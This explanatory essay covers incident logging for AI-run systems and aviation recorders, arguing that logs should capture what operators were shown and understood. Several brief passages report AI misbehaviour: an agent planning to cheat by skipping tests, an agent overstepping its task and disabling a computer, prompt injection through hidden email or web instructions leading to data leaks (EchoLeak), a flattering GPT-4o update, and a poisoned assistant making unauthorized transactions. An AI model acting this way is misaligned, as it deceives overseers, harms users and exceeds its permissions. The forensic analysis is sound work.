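# Logging what operators understood, as well as what the machine did, in AI-run systems

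## Why a record of the machine may not explain a human mistake

In an AI-run system, AI chooses or carries out most of the actions, and people called operators supervise, direct or approve them while the system runs. Most such systems keep a log, which investigators can use after an accident to reconstruct in detail what the system did. The log may not explain why a person let the system do it. Engineers, investigators and the people who would be recorded at work disagree about what else to record.

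In an invented case, a water company runs an AI system that schedules its pumps and valves overnight. One operator must approve any step that interrupts supply. At 02:14 the system proposes closing valve 31 so that a crew can repair a leak, and nine seconds later she clicks Approve. The valve closes, a dialysis clinic loses its water during a night session, and two patients end up in intensive care. The log of what the system did is complete, with the sensor readings, the version of the AI model, the model's written reasoning (which mentions the clinic), the command to the valve and the time of every step. Its only entry about the operator is "user 7, approved, 02:14:32".

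That line is consistent with at least four explanations. The approval screen may have shown only the valve's number and the length of the repair. It may have listed the clinic in a corner where she did not look. She may have thought "clinic: reserve line" meant that the clinic had a reserve to fall back on, when it meant that the clinic was already running on its reserve, through valve 31. Or she may have understood exactly what would happen, but the console only let her refuse the whole night's schedule, including the leak repair.

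### The chain an investigator must rebuild

To choose among those stories, an investigator has to reconstruct five things: the state the system was in, what the interface displayed, what the operator noticed, what the operator took it to mean, and what the operator did. Three kinds of record can provide evidence about these. A machine log contains the system's inputs, outputs, internal states and actions. An interface record contains what the system displayed and what the operator did at the controls, with times. An operator record contains the operator's voice, video, gaze or answers to questions about what they expect.

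| Step | What the water company knows | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's state | Valve 31 fed the clinic's only working line | Machine log |
| What the interface displayed | Nothing | Interface record |
| What the operator noticed | Nothing | Operator record (gaze, speech), in part |
| What the operator took it to mean | Nothing | Operator record (speech, answers), in part |
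| What the operator did | She clicked Approve after nine seconds | Machine log, interface record |

Better logging of the machine would fill few of those gaps. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that developers keep every input and output of an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself), including the instructions it received, the web pages it read, its reasoning text, its actions and the time of each. Their list also includes the results that the software returns to a user in a chat window, which covers part of what the interface displayed. They sort "cognitive errors" into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, applying categories from research on human error to the agent's errors. Under their proposal, an investigator may have pages of reasoning from the model, which they warn is not always faithful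 to how the model reached its answer, but nothing comparable from the person who approved the action.

Public descriptions of AI agents show a similar imbalance. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, audited 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts to see what a reader could learn about how people control these systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed the monitoring traces that an agent leaves, but only 6 clearly showed the points where a person or a policy could stop an action. The audit covers only public material, and developers may have controls that they do not describe.

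### Four places where the chain can break

Sometimes the interface does not show the operator the information that matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one low-level command. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood their agents mostly through what they could directly observe and review, and were much less sure about the decisions and data use they could not see. The remedy in such cases is to change the display. If the water company's screen never named the clinic, retraining the operator would not fix the screen for whoever works the next shift.

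In other cases the interface shows the information but the operator does not notice it. For example, an airliner's autopilot has modes, which are settings that determine how it behaves. When the mode changes, the main flight display briefly draws a green box around the new one. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research reporting that pilots miss 30–40 percent of these changes. A record that the display worked is therefore weak evidence that the pilot knew the mode had changed. The remedies are ones that help the operator notice, such as a more prominent signal, a lighter workload, or fewer competing prompts.

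Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it. Effort seems to be one cause. Shi and DiFranzo cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people could accept an AI recommendation because checking it took more effort than relying on it. Repetition may be another cause. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals can reflect fatigue and should not count as a stable preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. A machine log of that day would record those approvals as valid, but the approvals alone would not show which participants had stopped reading and which had read and misunderstood.

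An operator can notice information and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The best-studied example in aviation is mode confusion, which Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, defines as a system being in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) extends the term to crews who do not fully understand what the automation does in a given mode. Displays also have modes. A navigation map can put either north or the aircraft's direction of travel at the top, and a pilot who mistakes one setting for the other may see every symbol and still turn the wrong way. According to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005), confusion between those two settings may have contributed to the crash of a Thai Airways Airbus A310 in Nepal.

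Mode confusion describes an outcome that can have more than one cause. One pilot may never see the green box, while another sees it but misjudges what the new mode will do. A brighter box would help only the first pilot. The second needs clearer wording, training, or a simpler machine.

There is some reason to examine the machine's design before blaming a pilot or their training, since even specialists can overlook some of the ways a system changes mode. Joshi and colleagues cite an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, in which 73% had at some time selected a wrong mode by accident and 61% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. They then examined the design of a flight guidance system, which steers the aircraft towards a chosen heading or altitude. They began with nineteen known ways for the system to enter one of its default modes, and automated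 proof tools found two more that people who knew the specification well had missed.

Finally, the operator may understand the situation correctly but be unable to act on it, or choose not to. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents can work faster than any human supervisor, and that emergency stops and rollbacks may be useless once an agent has done something irreversible. Even a slow system can leave the operator no chance to intervene. In an example from Shi and DiFranzo, the box asking for consent appears after the payment has gone out. The operator's options may also be too limited. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people reject one action without rejecting the whole approach, which the invented console did not allow. Operators in these situations need time, authority and a stop control that works. If the operator could have acted but chose not to,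 the cause may lie further away, such as a manager's pressure to finish the repair before morning.

A misreading is an operator's false belief about what the system is doing, has done or will do. An operator who knew that the clinic would lose its water did not misread the system, but her click would leave the same line in the log as a click by someone who had no idea.

It is hard to say how often each break occurs. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) had two experts review 200 reports from a German incident reporting system for failures of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. They found such failures in 81.5% of the cases: 38.0% in perceiving the facts, 31.5% in understanding them and 12.0% in projecting them forward. But the scheme they used, *Endsley's taxonomy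 of Situation Awareness errors*, groups data that was not available with data that the person failed to observe, although the first problem calls for a new display and the second for help with attention. The percentages from anaesthesia also do not transfer to people supervising AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that empirical research has only begun to look at how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

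### What the two flight recorders hold

Aviation has faced this problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from its safety investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, states that the sole objective of these investigations is to prevent recurrence, not to assign blame or liability, in its *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015). Any court or disciplinary proceedings are kept separate. "The pilot made a mistake" is too vague to help prevent a recurrence, because investigators cannot recommend anything useful until they know which step failed.

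Large airliners carry two crash-protected devices to help investigators. One of them, the flight data recorder, is the aircraft's machine log and stores measurements of the aircraft. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's guide *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, newly built aircraft must track at least 88 measurements, including altitude, airspeed and heading, and some recorders can follow more than 1,000 others, from flap position to autopilot mode. Investigators can use this log to animate the whole flight and find out which mode the autopilot was in, but not which mode the pilots thought it was in.

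The cockpit voice recorder provides more evidence of what the crew understood. It stores radio traffic and flight deck sounds such as conversation, warnings, engine noise and the clicks of switches. It can also capture what pilots have noticed and what they intend, when they talk through what they are doing. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, describes a case in which this evidence was lost. In July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus A320, cleared to land at San Francisco, lined up with a taxiway beside the runway. It descended to 100 feet above the ground and passed over two waiting aircraft before it began to climb away. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious the event was. The NTSB still identified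 several serious safety issues, but it had no direct evidence of how the crew had perceived their surroundings or made their decisions. The new rule raises the minimum to 25 hours on newly built aircraft.

A longer tape would not have answered every question, because pilots do not say aloud all that they see, and they also communicate without words. ICAO's *Manual on Flight Crew-Machine Interface Recordings* (2021) gives the example of a crew member pointing at a faulty gauge, which neither recorder captures. ICAO adds that many investigations could not fully explain an accident from the two recorders, and this problem led to its later rule on recording what cockpit displays show.

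### Beliefs are inferred

Investigators cannot record an operator's beliefs directly, so they infer them from what was on the screen, what the person did next, what they said at the time and what they remember afterwards. Suppose the water company had kept an interface record, and it showed that the clinic's name was in large type in the middle of the approval screen for all nine seconds. That would rule out the possibility that the screen never named the clinic, and make it less likely that the operator failed to see the name. It would not show whether she misunderstood or had no practical way to refuse. An audio recording of her saying "fine, they've got the reserve" would strongly suggest a misunderstanding, but the investigator would still be inferring her belief from her words.

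Researchers who study mode confusion face the same limit. Rushby's method is to write down a mental model that an operator might plausibly hold and look for places where it differs from the system's actual behavior. This can show where a design could mislead operators before it does, but it can't establish that a particular pilot held that model on a particular flight.

More records can strengthen an inference about what an operator understood but can never complete it, so people disagree about how many are worth having. Four views recur. The first is that a thorough machine log is enough, because the faults most worth fixing are in the system. The second is that logs should also cover the interface, so that investigators know what the operator had in front of them and which controls they used. The third is that the record should include the operator too. The NTSB takes this view of aircraft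 in *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, and has long called for cameras in the cockpit. The fourth is that systems should record operators as little as possible, for reasons that include privacy, security and cost. The NTSB reports that the FAA has cited these three concerns for not requiring such equipment.

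## The view that a good machine log is enough

Researchers who write about investigating AI incidents mostly ask for better machine logs, as do the European rules on high-risk AI. Together they make a strong case for recording the system thoroughly and not recording what the operator understood, though they do not claim that an operator's beliefs are unimportant.

### The case for recording only the machine

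Machine logs are easier to collect than camera footage or interviews, because the software writes them while it runs. But a draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), warns that logging adds complexity and can reduce a system's performance. Still, some AI companies already keep much of what an investigator would want. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their proposal, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies.

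The entries are also exact. An operator questioned a week after an accident may misremember the order of events, but a log with reliable timestamps preserves it. An agent's written reasoning can help too. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping software tests.

An investigator can also run the machine again, which nobody can do with a person. If the water company had kept the model's version, its settings and all its input from that night, an investigator could feed in the same data and see whether the system still proposed closing valve 31. She could then change one entry, such as marking the clinic's reserve line as its only working line, and see whether the proposal changed.

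Some failures involve no action by the operator, so recording the operator would not help explain them. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let attackers extract confidential data without the user doing anything. Instructions hidden in an email led the underlying model to reveal the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues argue that a full diagnosis would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the documents describing Copilot's defenses.

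A machine log may even be enough to recover what was on the screen. If the same data and software always produce the same screen, the company can rebuild it afterwards, as investigators did in part for the cockpit displays of Air France flight 447. The water company would load the data from 02:14 into that night's version of the approval screen and look for the clinic's name. The log must hold every value the screen used, and the company must still have that version of the software. The company also needs the operator's settings, because in a small window the clinic's name might have been below the visible part of the page. The method fails where AI writes the screen's text each time, since a second run may produce different words.

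A machine log also does not require recording the operator with a camera and microphone, but it can still contain information about her. The log that Ezell and colleagues propose includes users' prompts, location data and user identifiers, which they would anonymize. An operator who directs an agent by typing to it would leave a detailed record of her work, and workplace and data-protection law can apply to that record too.

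Perhaps the best reason to concentrate on the machine is that a fix there reaches everyone who uses it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. Records of individual users could show that the model flattered them, but they would not reveal a cause in its training.

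### What Ezell and colleagues would keep

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failures into three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer supplies for every use) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools). Contextual factors come from how the user defined the particular task, which tools the agent had and what information it could find. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent itself makes because of system and contextual factors.

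One incident can involve a contextual factor, a system factor and a cognitive error. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and weak filtering of the agent's inputs is a system factor. The cognitive error may be that the agent failed to tell the page's instructions from the user's. Each type suggests a different repair, such as blocking known malicious sites or improving the filter.

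In this framework, a failure of understanding is always the agent's. In another of the paper's examples, an agent adding card payments to a website misunderstands what a subscription involves, so it doesn't write the code that bills customers repeatedly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for an observable flaw in the agent's work and do not assume that the agent has a humanlike mind.

To test which factors contributed to an incident, they ask for three kinds of information.

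| Kind of information | What developers should keep or provide | What it could show the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers | The data the system read, its reasoning and its command to valve 31 |
| System documentation and access | Technical documents, a list of changes for each version and, in serious cases, access for investigators to rerun the system | Whether a recent update changed how the system treats clinics |
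| Tool information | What the agent tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, the tool's state before, during and after, and any errors | Whether the valve software described the clinic's line correctly |

Developers could include a redacted log in an incident report and give investigators the full version on request. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. They also suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or could do more harm, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. Some customers have agreements under which the AI company stores nothing by default, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

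None of the three kinds of information would show the water company what its operator thought "reserve line" meant. The paper discusses users' understanding only briefly. It mentions that Anthropic changed a system prompt in 2024 to stop its model Claude from calling recent news unverified. The authors suspect that users may have been misled if they did not understand why the model seemed unaware of such events. They also note that a prompt may not make the user's intention clear, and that developers could ask users for details such as the permissions they gave an agent. These details would help explain what the agent could do, but not what the user expected it to do.

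A machine log can omit even the user's actions. If an agent works in a web browser, its log may consist of snapshots of the pages it visited. Ezell and colleagues point out that these may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a website's data-collection policy in an earlier session. An investigator would then have to establish whether the user agreed before asking what they understood.

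### A user who forgot about his agent

A small incident from 2024, which Ezell and colleagues cite, shows both the value and the limits of the machine log. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to his desktop computer over his network. The agent then made changes he had not intended, which left the computer unusable. Shlegeris wrote in his public account that he had walked away and promptly forgotten he had started the agent.

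A good log would contain the user's request and every command the agent ran. That would be enough to show where the agent went beyond its task. It would also justify an obvious fix, which is to stop agents from changing a system when a user has asked only for a connection. The fix would help whether or not the user was paying attention.

But the same log could come from a user who watched every command and believed they were all harmless. That user needs a clearer account of what each command will do, while a user who has left the room needs an alert, or an agent that stops and waits for him. Shlegeris settled the matter by describing what he had done. That was easy when the damage was to his own computer, but an operator who fears for her job may be less forthcoming.

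### Replay has limits of its own

Rerunning an incident is harder than it sounds. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) set out a method for investigating AI systems with evidence that could withstand a challenge in court or before a regulator. They argue that what investigators can conclude depends first on how much of the system they can access.

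They illustrate this with an invented financial advice firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction. The company that supplied the model has its weights (the numbers that training produced) and its training data, and traces the behavior to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The advice firm has the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of the assistant's actions, and can reconstruct part of what happened with medium confidence. The regulator sees only the assistant's inputs and outputs, and the model has changed by the time it looks. It can establish that the assistant behaved harmfully, but cannot tell which of the possible causes was responsible.

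Most organizations that use somebody else's model are in the advice firm's position. The water company could show what the model received and what it proposed, but it could not look inside the model, which it had bought from a supplier. A machine log that engineers would call complete may therefore be spread over several companies, some of which have no duty to share their part.

Even with the right records, a second run may differ from the first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several reasons, including the random seed, changes in the available documents and tools, how the provider routes requests between models, and the provider's unannounced updates. The evidence closest to the incident also disappears first. The full text a model received, including its instructions and any documents it retrieved, is usually lost with the request unless someone arranged to save it.

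To address unannounced updates, they propose model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behavior and the exact model, configuration and retrieved data that produced it. They say the field still needs this capability. Without it, an outside investigator may rerun an incident on a different model from the one that caused it and have no way to tell. Rebuilding a screen has the same weakness wherever the screen displays model output.

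Better engineering could overcome many of these problems, so they are more a reason to improve the machine log than to give up on it. The absence of the operator is a different kind of gap. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of possible causes includes poisoned data, hidden instructions, gradual changes in a model's behavior, tampering by a supplier, and a model that works as intended but still does harm, but it doesn't include an employee who reviewed the assistant's advice and misread it.

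### Robots and the handover of control

Research on robots focuses more on the people involved, perhaps because a person may have to take over while a machine is moving. Simply stopping the robot can be dangerous if it is balancing or carrying a load. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, recommends logging authorization decisions and interventions alongside the robot's observations, its proposed actions and what it did. It also recommends that companies record human corrections and near misses as well as accidents, since more frequent interventions can be a sign that the margin of safety is shrinking.

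The survey's advice on handovers comes closest to the operator's point of view. When control passes from a robot to a person, the record should show who or what was in control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the person took over. Without this, an investigator may be unable to tell whether each was waiting for the other to act. The survey also recommends that a handover tell the person about the current hazard, the actions available and the time left to respond. Logging those items would give a partial interface record, but it would not show whether the person took them in.

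Adding corrections and interventions to a machine log is sensible, and it takes little extra work when the system already receives them as commands. But people correct only what they notice. The water company's operator approved the closure without seeing the clinic's name, so the log held one line. If she had seen the name and refused, the log would have held her refusal and perhaps her reason. Operators who misread a system often leave no correction, so a log of interventions will tend to contain the least information about the cases where an investigator most needs to know what someone believed.

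### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). "High-risk" is a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists the purposes of these records as detecting risks and major modifications, letting providers follow a system's behavior after it goes on sale, and helping deployers monitor its use. A provider is an organization that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is one that uses it, such as the water company.

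Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers. As the EU adopted them in 2024, both articles require organizations to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe, an investigator can often recover a log if it exists, so a law that makes companies keep one removes a common obstacle to investigation.

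The Act covers the operator's understanding separately, in Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. According to VDE, this includes understanding what the system can and cannot do, monitoring it, interpreting its outputs correctly, resisting automation bias, overriding or disregarding an output, and stopping the system. Every explanation for the water operator's click involves a failure of one of these abilities. A screen that never named the clinic would have kept her from monitoring the plan properly, and a console that only let her refuse the whole schedule would have limited her ability to override it.

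The Act requires companies to make correct interpretation possible, but the logging duties that VDE describes do not include recording whether an operator interpreted anything correctly. A company could meet those duties and still be unable to show, after an accident, that its oversight worked.

The logging rules cover the people doing the checking in one case, remote biometric identification. These systems recognize people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Article 12(3) requires their logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Like "user 7" in the water company's log, this would help an investigator find the right people to question, but it would not show which two photographs they compared on screen, how long they looked, or why they accepted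 the match.

### What the draft standards would add

Standards will fill in much of the detail. Companies that follow a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards body CEN has drafted one on logging, EN 18229-1, which refers to an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970. Neither was final when Smith (2026) described them in *Two standards, one architecture* in June 2026. The European draft had just gone out for comment, and the international one had reached its final draft. The StandICT project's standards catalogue still listed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft in September 2026. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), already has 2026 in the standard's title but offers only the December 2025 draft for sale.

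The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists broad purposes for logging, including helping deployers monitor the system, but it defines traceability under Article 12 narrowly. Traceability means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The water company's system might easily pass that test, even though two patients ended up in intensive care, because it was the right version and was scheduling valves as intended.

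The draft's examples of events also come mainly from the machine: changes in sensor readings, performance, security status and the quality of stored data. The provider has to match the level of detail to the possible harm. For example, where harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute it. The part on biometric systems includes a clause on the people involved in reviews.

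ISO/IEC's draft lets a log record more about the operator. It sorts the triggers for a log entry into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, and VDE describes the last group as interventions by users or operators. The draft gives a user's override as an example of an event. It also defines a transfer of control from one controller to another, which the person taking over may confirm. A log entry can even be a screenshot, so a company could save the approval screen whenever an operator clicked and still be within the standard.

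In VDE's summary, however, the information that logs must contain, as opposed to what they may contain, is mostly about errors: what went wrong, how the system tried to recover, whether it notified a user, and the time and component involved. User identities are included where privacy permits. A record that the system notified someone is useful, but it doesn't show that the message was clear or that anyone read it.

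Both drafts allow companies to go further, because they base the choice of which events to log on risk. If the water company had listed "operator approves a closure without realizing whom it affects" among its hazards, it would have had a reason to log what the approval screen displayed. A company that considers only faults in the model will probably log only what the model does.

Human oversight is getting its own standards, separate from those for logging. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a European draft on oversight, EN 18229-3, which DIN published in August 2026 and opened for comment until 7 October. The contents list DIN gives for it includes requirements for the review process and interface of biometric systems, and measures to keep reviewers independent. International guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, was also at the draft stage in November 2025, according to DIN's *Information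 technology* (2025). With separate documents, a company could follow the oversight standard when it designs the approval screen and the logging standard when it designs the log, and never connect the two.

CEN's draft counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, which could help with operators who leave no correction on record. The water company could have logged an event if its operator approved the closure without opening the clinic's record. Such an entry at 02:14 would have been good evidence that she never checked. If she had opened the record, the company would still have had to find out how she interpreted the words "reserve line".

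## What the crew was shown and what it did: aviation's interface record

The second view is that a log should also cover the interface. Aviation has taken this idea further than most industries. In 2018 ICAO adopted an international standard for recording cockpit displays and switches, and two French investigations show why people had asked for one.

### A crash with no record of the screens

In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 (F-GGED) hit high ground near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 people. It had been descending much too fast. A leading explanation was that the pilots meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which nearly the same figures on the control panel meant 3,300 feet per minute.

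The French commission of inquiry could not confirm what the pilots had seen. In *Recommendations Concerning Instruments*, it said that recorders stored no visual information, neither the instrument screens nor the crew's body language, which made it impossible to establish the course of the accident with any certainty. In recommendation 43.4, the commission called for studies into recording images of the instrument panels and the flight deck on protected media, synchronized with the other recorders.

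The commission had other problems with its evidence. A long, low-intensity fire had destroyed the tape in the flight data recorder, even though the recorder met the fire standards of the time. The cockpit microphone had picked up the crew so poorly that investigators had to study the recording extensively to make out the words. An intact tape and a clear voice recording might have settled some of the open questions without pictures.

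Recommendation 43.4 also combined a proposal to record the interface, through pictures of the instrument panel, with one to record the operator, through pictures of the crew's gestures. ICAO's standard later adopted only the panel pictures.

### Rebuilding the displays of Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447 is a clearer case, because both recorders survived and investigators still did not know exactly what one of the pilots was shown. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

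Search teams recovered the recorders in May 2011. The French air accident investigation bureau told a seminar of investigators that it took hours to understand what had happened (BEA, 2012). Understanding why took longer, and with no images from the flight deck, the bureau had to reconstruct what the right-hand flight screen had displayed to the co-pilot who was flying.

An important part of that screen was the flight director, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot how to steer. A pilot who keeps the aircraft symbol on the bars follows the path the automation has calculated. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) states that the flight data recorder recorded whether the bars were visible, but not where they were on the screen. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* is therefore slightly too broad in stating that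 the recorder could not record the flight director's behavior.

The bars' position mattered because it may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The bars vanished and returned several times after the autopilot disconnected. From 02:10:26 to 02:10:36 they guided him towards a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and when they came back at 02:10:42 the target was 1,400 feet per minute.

To work out where the bars had been, investigators needed the airspeed from the right-hand measuring system. The recorder normally stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand screen, but if that value became invalid, it switched to the one on the right without marking the change. Investigators reconstructed the rest from flight computers also recovered from the seabed and from maintenance messages the aircraft had transmitted before it crashed. The computers' fault messages had no accurate times, so investigators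 had to match them against the two flight recorders.

| What the pilots had in front of them | How investigators worked it out | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed on the right-hand screen | Recorded flight data, fault messages and maintenance messages | Only partly known for about 42 seconds, because two different histories of the icing fitted the evidence |
| Position of the flight director bars | Recalculation from the automation's modes and the airspeeds | A narrow range at some times, but only an upper limit for two periods totalling 14 seconds |
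| List of warning messages | The order in which faults appeared in the computers | The list had room for seven lines, and investigators had to assume that nobody had cleared any to see more |
| Recommended maximum altitude | A simulation using recorded weight and temperature | Investigators had to assume one setting that the crew could have changed |

Investigators could check the last of these calculations against the voice recorder. At 01:52 a pilot remarked that the recommended maximum had moved to "three seventy-five", or 37,500 feet, and the simulation produced the same figure for about that time. Nobody read the position of the flight director bars aloud, so investigators could not check it the same way.

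Investigators also had to infer some of the crew's actions. The procedure for unreliable airspeed tells pilots to switch the flight directors off, but the recorder did not log presses of the buttons that do this. BEA concluded that nobody had pressed them, because the flight director bars changed too simultaneously for a person to have caused it. That inference seems sound, but an earlier one was wrong. Before they had the recorders, investigators inferred from a maintenance message that the crew had selected a different guidance mode. The recorded data later showed that the crew had never done so, and that the system did not check for that mode before it sent the message.

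### What the rebuilt screen could not settle

Even a perfect reconstruction would not have shown whether the pilot was following the bars. The BEA judged that he "likely attempted" to. On his screen, the aircraft symbol stayed close to the horizontal bar and on average slightly above it. He may have thought the bars would keep him at cruising altitude, without realizing that their mode had changed. If so, this was a case of mode confusion.

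But the pilot may have had another reason to hold the nose up. The bars could have called for an angle of about 12.5 degrees, which is also the angle pilots learn to hold if a stall warning sounds during take-off. He may have remembered that number, applied it at the wrong altitude, and been reassured when the bars matched it. AIN's headline, in which the pilot "slavishly" followed the bars, is more definite than the evidence allows.

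A recording of the actual screen would have helped to separate these explanations. Investigators had a detailed record of his control stick movements. With exact bar positions, they could have checked whether those movements followed the bar up and down or stayed near one remembered angle. They could still try this comparison with a range of possible bar positions, but the result would be weaker.

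The bureau also used its calculations to animate the screen, and played the animation with the voice recording. It found this useful for showing its human factors specialists how fast everything had happened, but the specialists did not base their analysis on it, and the bureau warned that such animations are of limited use for interpretation. One reason for caution is that a viewer who knows how the flight ended also knows which part of the screen to watch, while the pilot may have been looking elsewhere.

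After the accident, the French bureau asked regulators to require that recorders store the position of the flight director bars and the values shown on the right-hand screen. It also asked ICAO to require an image recorder that covers the whole instrument panel.

### What ICAO's standard requires

ICAO was considering a rule of this kind by 2016. Avionics (2017) obtained a letter in which ICAO consulted its member states on a draft. ICAO's stated reason was that existing recorders lacked data that investigators needed to analyze human performance. The draft specified "image sensors" that would capture the displays and the aircraft's responses to the pilots' inputs, but would not capture the pilots' movements. Other news outlets had reported the letter as a call for video cameras in new cockpits.

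The broader wording that ICAO adopted in 2018 allows "sensors or other electronic means", so a manufacturer can copy the signal sent to a screen without putting a camera in the cockpit. Privacy concerns kept ICAO from requiring cockpit image recorders.

The standard is in Annex 6, ICAO's rules for operating aircraft, which member states put into their own regulations. *Compliance to Annex-6-Part 1* (2023), from the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka, keeps closely to ICAO's wording. The requirement covers aircraft with a maximum take-off mass over 27,000 kg, a threshold every current Boeing and Airbus airliner exceeds. It applies only if the manufacturer applied for a type certificate, the official approval of a new design, on or after 1 January 2023. For aircraft between 5,700 and 27,000 kg, the same text is a recommendation.

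An aircraft under the rule must have a crash-protected recorder that stores what its electronic displays show the crew. The recording must cover the main flight and navigation screens, the engine and system-monitoring screens, crew alerts, the standby instruments, and displays of traffic, terrain and weather. As far as practical, it must also cover electronic flight bags, the devices on which pilots keep charts and manuals. The recorder must also capture any switch or selector that affects how the aircraft operates or navigates, and the crew's choices between normal and alternate systems.

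Investigators must be able to line up this record with the cockpit audio, which could help a great deal in identifying a misreading. If a pilot says "that's not right", what he means may not be clear from the words alone, but an investigator who can see what changed on the screens a second earlier is much more likely to work it out.

The Sri Lankan rules require the screen recorder to keep only the last two hours, though a manufacturer can choose to store more. The same rules require voice recorders to keep 25 hours on aircraft over 27,000 kg built since the start of 2022. So if a crew on a future airliner lined up with a taxiway, as the Air Canada crew did at San Francisco, and flew on for several hours before anyone understood how serious the mistake was, the voice recording would survive but the screen recording might be overwritten.

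If a manufacturer does use cameras, they must not capture the heads and shoulders of pilots in their normal seats. An earlier specification from EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, had a similar limit. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) described it as placing cameras behind or above the pilots, facing forward to show the instruments, the controls and the pilots' hands. Two hours of pictures from one camera, about 12,600 images, would need roughly three gigabytes of crash-protected memory, much more than the voice and data recorders of the time needed.

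A camera in that position could record the crew's gestures, which a copy of the screen signal cannot. If a crew member pointed at a faulty gauge, as in ICAO's example, screen capture would show the gauge fluctuating but not the gesture, which is the evidence that someone had noticed. A manufacturer that avoids cameras to protect privacy therefore loses some information about the crew's actions as well as their faces.

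### How to copy a screen and a switch

In many cockpits, one computer draws the picture and a separate unit displays it. ICAO's *Doc 10101 Corrigendum № 1* (2021), a set of corrected pages for its manual on these recordings, describes a splitter between the two that sends one copy of the signal to the screen and another to the recorder. The splitter does not work if the display unit draws the picture itself. Such units are common in small aircraft and business jets, and the industry is moving towards them. A splitter on a fiber-optic cable also divides the light, so a poor installation could weaken the picture the pilots rely on.

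A copy of the signal taken before it reaches the display may also differ from what the pilots saw. Some display units add parts of the image themselves, and a splitter placed before the display would miss those parts. It would also record a normal picture even if the screen had gone dark. The manufacturer has to know where each part of the image comes from before it can claim to have recorded what the crew was shown.

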